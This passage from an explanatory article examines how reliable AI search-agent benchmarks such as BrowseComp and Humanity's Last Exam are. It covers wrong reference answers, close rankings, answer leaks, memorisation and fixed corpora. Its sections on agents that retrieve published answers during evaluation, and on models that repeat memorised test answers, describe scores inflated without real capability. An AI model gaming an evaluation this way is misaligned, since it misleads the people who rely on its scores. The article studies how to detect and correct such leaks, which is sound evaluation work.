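| Published research directly contradicts the reference answer | 30% |
| Published research supports it | 50% |
| The verdict depends on interpretation | 20% |

FutureHouse's more exact estimate was that 29% of the answers were contradicted, with a margin of 3.7 points. Like the interval for BrowseComp-Plus, this margin does not account for mistakes by the agent or the experts.

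The 30% of answers that were contradicted are probably wrong, so a model that knows the subject loses the point on those questions. Some may still be right, if the published paper is mistaken or describes slightly different conditions. For the 20% where the verdict depends on interpretation, the reference answer may be defensible, but so may another. Adding the two figures and calling half the questions wrong would overstate what the review found.

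The way the exam was built helps to explain the high error rate. Its makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which also raised the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

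Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, did their own review and revised their paper in September 2025. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to about 18% of a subset of questions in these fields. The figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Suppose three experts review each question, and each wrongly objects to a sound answer 5% of the time. If one objection is enough, they will reject 14% of the sound answers. If two must object, they will reject less than 1%. But if each expert recognises a wrong answer only half the time, perhaps because the decisive paper is obscure, requiring one objection catches 88% of the wrong answers, while requiring two catches only 50%. Requiring one objection gives too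 high an error rate, and requiring two may give one that is too low, so it is better to have the experts discuss each objection and look at the evidence than to count votes.

FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Scores on this set are easier to trust, but it is not a random sample of the exam. If an AI agent helped to choose which questions to keep, the set may also favour models that interpret the literature the way that agent does.

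These rates probably don't apply to search benchmarks. A dispute about a chemical mechanism may take an expert days to resolve, while a BrowseComp clue usually concerns a date, a name or a job that somebody can look up.

### The highest score an agent can expect

A perfect agent loses all credit for a question if the reference answer is wrong, while other errors may lower its score much less. The ten errors in the sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions show this difference, assuming the agent always finds a valid answer and picks at random when there are several.

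- Three questions had two or three different answers. The agent would lose an average of 1.7 points on these, out of 200.
- Four questions had a false clue. The agent would lose nothing if it overlooked the clue, or 4 points if it insisted that every clue be true.
- Three questions had several names for the same answer. The agent would lose nothing with a lenient grader, or an average of 1.8 points with one that accepted only the original name.

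The highest expected score is therefore about 96% to 99%, even though 5% of the questions are flawed. Errors that the audit missed, especially wrong reference answers, would lower it further.

The limit would be much lower on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If FutureHouse is right about the 29%, a model that always gave the answer supported by the literature could score no more than 71%. A higher score would mean either that the audit was too harsh or that the model was repeating some of the exam's mistakes.

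Grader errors probably add little to this. Zhao, Chen and colleagues checked 200 of their automatic grader's decisions by hand and disagreed with only one.

### Rankings that depend on a few questions

Small leads are common on these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that, with the largest Qwen3 retriever, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.75%, Claude Opus 4 scored 36.14% and GPT-4.1 scored 35.42%. On 830 questions, those scores equal 305, 300 and 294 correct answers. If 5% of the questions were flawed, that would be about 42 questions, almost four times the 11-question gap between Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

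The FineVerify paper reports an even smaller lead. On the corrected sample of 200 questions, GPT-5-mini scored 60.5% with FineVerify and 59.5% with each of the two next-best methods, a difference of two questions. The team had corrected ten errors in that sample.

Since the team had used FineVerify to find those errors, the corrections might have favoured it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 150 other questions without correcting any. FineVerify again came first, with 64.0% against 63.3% for the runner-up, but that is a lead of one question, too small to show which of the leading methods is best. Its advantage over a single attempt was 10.7 points on these questions and 11.0 on the corrected ones, which is some reassurance that the corrections did not create that advantage.

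Chance alone could explain leads this small. The 95% interval for FineVerify's 60.5% runs from 53.5% to 67.0%. Adding questions narrows that interval, but it doesn't reduce the effect of flaws if the new questions are flawed at the same rate.

Statistical tests don't remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues compare systems with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If system A alone was right on *b* questions and system B alone on *c*, the usual form of the test calculates

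(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two equally good systems each correctly answer 40 sound questions that the other gets wrong. Among 42 flawed questions, A alone matches the reference on 27, because it tends to give the same kind of answer as the question writers, and B alone matches it on 5. Then *b* is 67, *c* is 45, and the result is 4.3. A's lead of 2.7 points would be significant, even though it comes entirely from flawed questions.

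Anyone comparing two systems with close scores can guard against this by auditing the questions where the systems' results differ. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 probably differ on a few hundred of the 830 questions, and auditing a random sample of those would show whether the flawed ones favour either model. The reviewers should not know which system gave which answer.

### Credit for guessing what the writer meant

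Flawed questions can reward an agent for being less careful. Suppose two agents find the article about *The Little Mermaid*. One accepts it because most of the clues fit, and is marked correct. The other looks up the medal, finds that it went to someone else, and keeps searching for an article that meets every constraint. It may run out of searches or settle on a worse answer. If four of 200 questions contain a false clue, the careful agent could score 2 percentage points lower than an equally capable but less careful one.

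The same questions distort the comparison between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy. An agent looks underconfident if it correctly doubts *The Little Mermaid* but gives it anyway, and overconfident if it is rightly certain of a second valid answer. A perfect agent that was always 100% confident but matched the reference on only 95% of the questions would have a calibration error of 5 points. GPT-5's lowest calibration error on BrowseComp-Plus was 9.1 points, so flawed questions could account for a noticeable part of it.

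A model that has memorised the answers gains the most, because it doesn't need the clues to be true. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 may have seen BrowseComp in training, since they answered about 26% and 20% of the questions without searching, while most other models answered less than 5%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 42 of the 80 BrowseComp questions in CMASS without tools. Only 37 of the 80 kept their original wording and answer, so at least five of its correct answers were to questions that the team had changed. The model may have known the facts or remembered the original questions, and its score doesn't show which.

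## Keeping questions sound after publication

A benchmark's questions and reference answers stay the same after publication, while the web, the facts and the models change. A question that passed every check can therefore fail a year later in any of five ways.

| What changes | Check to repeat | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts the question with its answer | Keyword screen on the question's own text, plus a review of agents' search records | Agents open one page and answer at once, and scores fall when the team blocks that page |
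| Models learn the underlying facts | Closed-book test on the newest models | Agents answer correctly after few searches or none |
| An evidence page vanishes or changes | A visit to every page in the evidence chain | Agents that used to solve the question stop solving it |
| The true answer changes | A new check of the reference answer against every constraint | Recent agents agree on the same different answer |
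| A new rival comes into being | A new run of the proposers | Agents' answers split between the reference answer and a newer one |

The first two changes raise scores and the other three usually lower them, so a steady average can hide both kinds of decay. The team has to track results question by question.

The closed-book test is the easiest to repeat, but it misses questions on which a model has only a strong hunch. Counting search turns helps find these. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a cluster of BrowseComp questions that agents finished in very few turns, probably because they already suspected the answer and only had to confirm it. The cluster largely disappeared on the newer benchmark's own questions.

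No benchmark team appears to have published the rate at which its evidence pages disappear. Questions that combine several sources are especially vulnerable to this loss. Those in EvoBrowseComp, which Wang and colleagues had AI agents write, draw on 4.2 websites on average. If a question needs four pages and each has a 5% chance of vanishing in any year, the chance that all four survive is 81% after one year and 66% after two. The loss is smaller if other pages carry the same facts. A team that saves a copy of each page can still confirm the reference answer, but an agent on the live web may be unable to.

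New rival answers probably appear slowly. In the earlier illustration, a drama had a 1 in 120,000 chance of meeting all three constraints of the television question. If broadcasters release 1,000 new dramas a year, the question has about a 0.8% chance of gaining a rival each year, and a benchmark of 300 such questions would gain two or three a year. Sequels and remakes with the same cast raise that number. A question about a period that has ended, such as albums released in 2025, cannot gain a new rival, but an archive that goes online may reveal an old one that nobody could find before.

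### Agents that find the published answers

Pang and colleagues distinguish external leaks, in which an agent retrieves a benchmark's answers from the web during the evaluation, from internal leaks, in which the model learned them in training. To measure external leaks, they examined the search records of five open agents on BrowseComp. A program flagged visits to and queries for benchmark material, and a model then confirmed that the retrieved text closely matched the question. They also compared the agents' scores with and without the known sources blocked.

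| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, unblocked | Accuracy on those runs, blocked | Overall score, unblocked | Overall score, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
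| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

Leaks inflate a score by roughly the share of runs with a leak multiplied by the accuracy that the leak adds. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of runs had a leak and the leak added 45.1 points, so the inflation is about 5.1 points. Counting every run with a leak as a false success would double the estimate, because the agent still solved almost half of those questions with the leaks blocked.

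Blocking did not change the order of the five agents, but Agents-A1 fell below Glasseeker-9B, the agent that Pang and colleagues trained, which scored 61.6%. Their block uses rules about known sources, so it may have missed copies elsewhere.

Anthropic has corrected its published scores for the same reason. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp score for a single agent from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the score for several agents working together from 86.81% to 86.57%. It lowered the corresponding scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.72% to 74.01% and from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic made these changes after an improved detector found cases that the first one had missed. The corrections cover only these extra cases, so they don't measure the full effect of leaks.

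Anthropic corrected its scores in two ways. For the single agents, it marked the newly flagged answers wrong (3 for Opus and 9 for Sonnet). For the groups of agents, it blocked the leaked material and reran the flagged questions. Opus still answered 8 of its 11 correctly, and Sonnet 5 of its 11. Marking every flagged answer wrong is therefore probably too harsh, though it costs less than a new run.

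Wang and colleagues consider BrowseComp compromised, citing a 2026 Anthropic post about Opus 4.6 as confirmation that the benchmark's answers have leaked into public data. The measured effects on scores are much smaller than "compromised" suggests, at least for evaluators who look for leaks and block them.

Older question sets can be far more exposed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran the open agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved a page that revealed the answer for 24% of the questions. On the other five, the share was 1% to 8%. Older sets mostly leaked more answers, probably because exam sites and forums have had longer to copy them.

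Pages that only named a benchmark did not reliably help the agent. On MedQA, another of the six sets, the agent scored 88.0% on questions whose search results included a suspected benchmark source and 92.8% on the rest. A check for leaks should therefore look for the answer beside the question, not just for the benchmark's name.

The same study puts the inflation at up to 4% for 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on those with no suspected source in the search results (20.8%). But the agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

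Even a high leak rate can inflate scores very little. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search, so leaked answers had little room to raise its score, which was 99% with search.

### Questions that depend on recent facts

One remedy is to write questions about events so recent that no model has learned about them and nobody has posted the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* does this in five steps:

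1. The team collects events from the past 90 days and discards any whose core facts were available earlier.
2. It removes widely reported events, since models may learn about those within days. For news, the filters reduced about 459,000 articles to about 1,000.
3. It removes events whose answers might change within the 90 days.
4. Writers include at least one clue that depends on a fact from those 90 days.
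5. Verifiers list every recent page in the evidence chain and look for older pages that would serve instead. If they find substitutes for all the recent pages, they discard the question.

The last step can let through a question that an agent could answer from older knowledge. A question survives if a single recent page has no substitute, even if a solver could answer without that page. In the question about the email marketing tool, for example, a security flaw disclosed in 2026 helps the solver work out a severity score, but the answer, 2020, is the year of a much older flaw. A model that remembered the older flaw from its description could ignore the recent clue. This seems to happen rarely, since every model scored below 2% in the closed-book test.

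The third step also has a gap, because an answer can stay the same for 90 days and change in the following month.

With search tools, the 11 models that the team tested scored far lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
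| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

*LiveBrowseComp* summarises the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, which fits nine of the 11 models. The average drop is 28.6 points. In the rankings, GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth.

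The team measures this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It reports 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 accounts for much of the drop. Recalculating the second correlation from the table gives 0.77 with all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2, so BrowseComp predicted the order of the other ten quite well.

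The team attributes the drop to models no longer being able to rely on what they already knew, and the long human trial supports this. But the size of the drop doesn't closely match how much each model could answer from memory. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 had answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts and GLM 5.1 had answered 23.3%, yet GLM 5.1 lost slightly more points. Partial knowledge may explain this, since it can suggest where to search without being enough to answer. Leaks may also have raised some of the BrowseComp scores, and recent questions remove that help too.

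The 90-day limit gives only approximate protection, because someone may have announced a fact before the window opened and models differ in how recent their training data is. The protection also wears off, since the questions date from the first half of 2026 and a model trained later may have learned the facts behind them. A score on LiveBrowseComp is easiest to interpret when the model's training data ends before the events in the questions. Replacing the questions every few months would maintain the protection, but the human checks make each new question expensive.

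Wang and colleagues reduce that labour by having agents write the questions. They plan to update EvoBrowseComp once a year. Each time, the most advanced models available will answer the old questions without tools, and the team will remove those that most of the models get right. The agents will then write replacements from newer facts. The removal rule could keep a question that only the strongest model can answer without tools, which would inflate only that model's score.

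Automation saves annotators' time, but it requires a lot of computing and lets more errors through. Writing the current 800 questions took about 40,000 GPU hours, and Wang and colleagues give the high cost as one reason for not updating more often. When people checked 400 randomly chosen questions against their recorded evidence, 87.8% passed every test. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, about 98 of the 800 questions have a fault.

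The best model on EvoBrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. The scores without tools are well above LiveBrowseComp's 2%, perhaps because EvoBrowseComp's definition of recent facts includes any since January 1, 2026, and Opus 4.8, which came out in late May, could have learned some of them in training.

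Low scores on new questions can also come from limits set by the test, such as EvoBrowseComp's limit of 40 tool calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its highest reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At the next setting down, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. A team that compares old and new questions should therefore give agents the same tool-call limit on both.

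### Freezing the evidence

The other remedy is a fixed corpus, as in BrowseComp-Plus and CMASS. Evidence in a fixed corpus cannot vanish, search rankings cannot drift, and no new rival answer can appear. Agents also cannot retrieve leaked answers unless the corpus contains them. Two teams can therefore run the same test a year apart and compare the results.

A fixed corpus does nothing about what models know. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave the CMASS questions to GPT-6.1 Sol with and without search.

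| Source of the questions | Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| DeepSearchQA | 71 | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| Total Recall QA | 68 | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| HotpotQA | 204 | 89.7% | 94.6% |

On the BrowseComp questions, more than half of the 100 available points were there before the first search. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the remaining room search fills. If *c* is the closed-book score and *s* the score with search, that share is

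(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With search, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 32.5 of a possible 47.5 percentage points, or about 68%. This equals its success rate on the questions it could not answer from memory, provided that searching never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Gemma 4 31B rose from 16.3% to 27.5%, which is about 13% of its possible gain. So the strongest model both knew more and was much better at searching.

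A fixed corpus also allows a more direct test, because annotators have recorded which documents support each answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) reports *evidence recall*, the share of those documents that an agent retrieved during its whole run. CMASS measures how many of a question's reasoning steps have support in what the agent found.

This measure can differ widely from accuracy. On the Total Recall QA questions, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 94.1% correctly with support for 79.7% of the steps. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B had support for 85.8% of the steps but answered only 57.4% correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol probably recalled or inferred what it had not looked up. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues keep the step annotations private to discourage developers from tuning their agents to them, and offer to score other teams' runs.

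The documents may also be in a model's training data. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took their documents from ClimbMix, a collection that developers use to train language models. They see this as useful for comparing what a model remembers with what it finds in the same material, but it makes a closed-book test even more necessary.

With a frozen corpus, a model can also be marked wrong for knowing newer facts. If a count has risen from five to six since the corpus was frozen, a newer model may answer six from memory and lose credit. Stating a reference date in the question, as K-BrowseComp requires, prevents this.

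A team could combine recent questions with a fixed corpus by writing questions about recent events and saving the relevant part of the web at the same time. Models trained before those events could not have memorized the facts or any leaked answers, and the saved pages would preserve the evidence for later comparisons. The protection against memorization would still weaken as newer models were trained on data from after the events.

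### Why scores have doubled

Deep Research led BrowseComp-ZH in April 2025 with 42.9%. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 85.4% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro at 82.4%. Their own Glasseeker-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, matched Deep Research's 42.9%.

Scores on the original BrowseComp are higher still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these figures for single agents:

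| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

A public leaderboard by Steel.dev, updated in October 2026, also lists the open model Kimi K3 at 91.2%. The highest figure it mentions is 93.3%, for several Claude Mythos 5 agents working together.

Better searching, wider knowledge and leaks could all have contributed to the rise. The evidence is strongest for better searching, because scores change a lot when only the search setup changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 74.6% on BrowseComp-ZH in the LiveBrowseComp team's tests, which had no special handling for long search histories. It scored 10.8 points higher in Pang and colleagues' software, even though that software blocked known leaks. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5-397B at 69.0% on BrowseComp with one way of handling a long history and 78.6% with another.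 Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone, 5.3 points below its score as a group.

Training an agent to search can also raise its scores. Pang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to produce Glasseeker-9B, which raised its score from 18.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp and from 32.1% to 64.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. Small models like these can answer few of the questions from memory. Somewhat larger open models from the Qwen3.5 family answered an average of only 1.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools. Memory and leaks can therefore explain little of Glasseeker's gain, although its training questions resemble those in the benchmarks and may have taught it how such questions work.

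Knowledge plays a bigger part for the largest models. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without any retrieval, close to GPT-5's 26% on BrowseComp-Plus in 2025, so the share of questions a model can answer outright may not have grown much between the two. GPT-6.1 Sol's much higher 52.5% comes from 80 questions whose evidence happened to be in ClimbMix, and these may concern better-known subjects. Closed-book scores also understate the value of knowledge, because they count only complete answers and not the good guesses that shorten a search.

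Leaks during search added between 0.1 and 5.1 points to the BrowseComp scores of the agents that Pang and colleagues examined, a small part of a rise of more than 40 points. The effect on BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart may be larger or smaller. Answers that a model learned in training are harder to isolate, because a closed-book test cannot distinguish them from general knowledge.

A benchmark team could distinguish real improvement from the effects of leaks and memorised answers by keeping some questions private from the start. Better searching and wider knowledge should raise scores on both private and published questions, so any extra gain on the published ones would come from leaks or memorised answers. The private set needs to be large, because with 300 private questions and scores around 85% to 90%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points.

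BrowseComp can now hardly distinguish the leading models. The top three in OpenAI's table are within 1.1 points of each other, or about 14 of the 1,266 questions. Changing the search service can shift a model's score by more than that. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, held the model fixed and compared search providers in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% range from 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes the scores of Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

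As agents improve, flawed questions also make up a growing share of the ones they miss. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 questions. If the errors found in BrowseComp-Plus are typical of the whole benchmark, even a perfect agent would lose 1 to 4 points, or about 13 to 51 questions, so flawed questions could account for up to half of the model's misses. An agent that scored above 99% would probably be repeating published answers. Agents can still improve a lot on more recent questions, as the highest LiveBrowseComp score that Pang and colleagues list is 51.0%, for Gemini 3 Pro.
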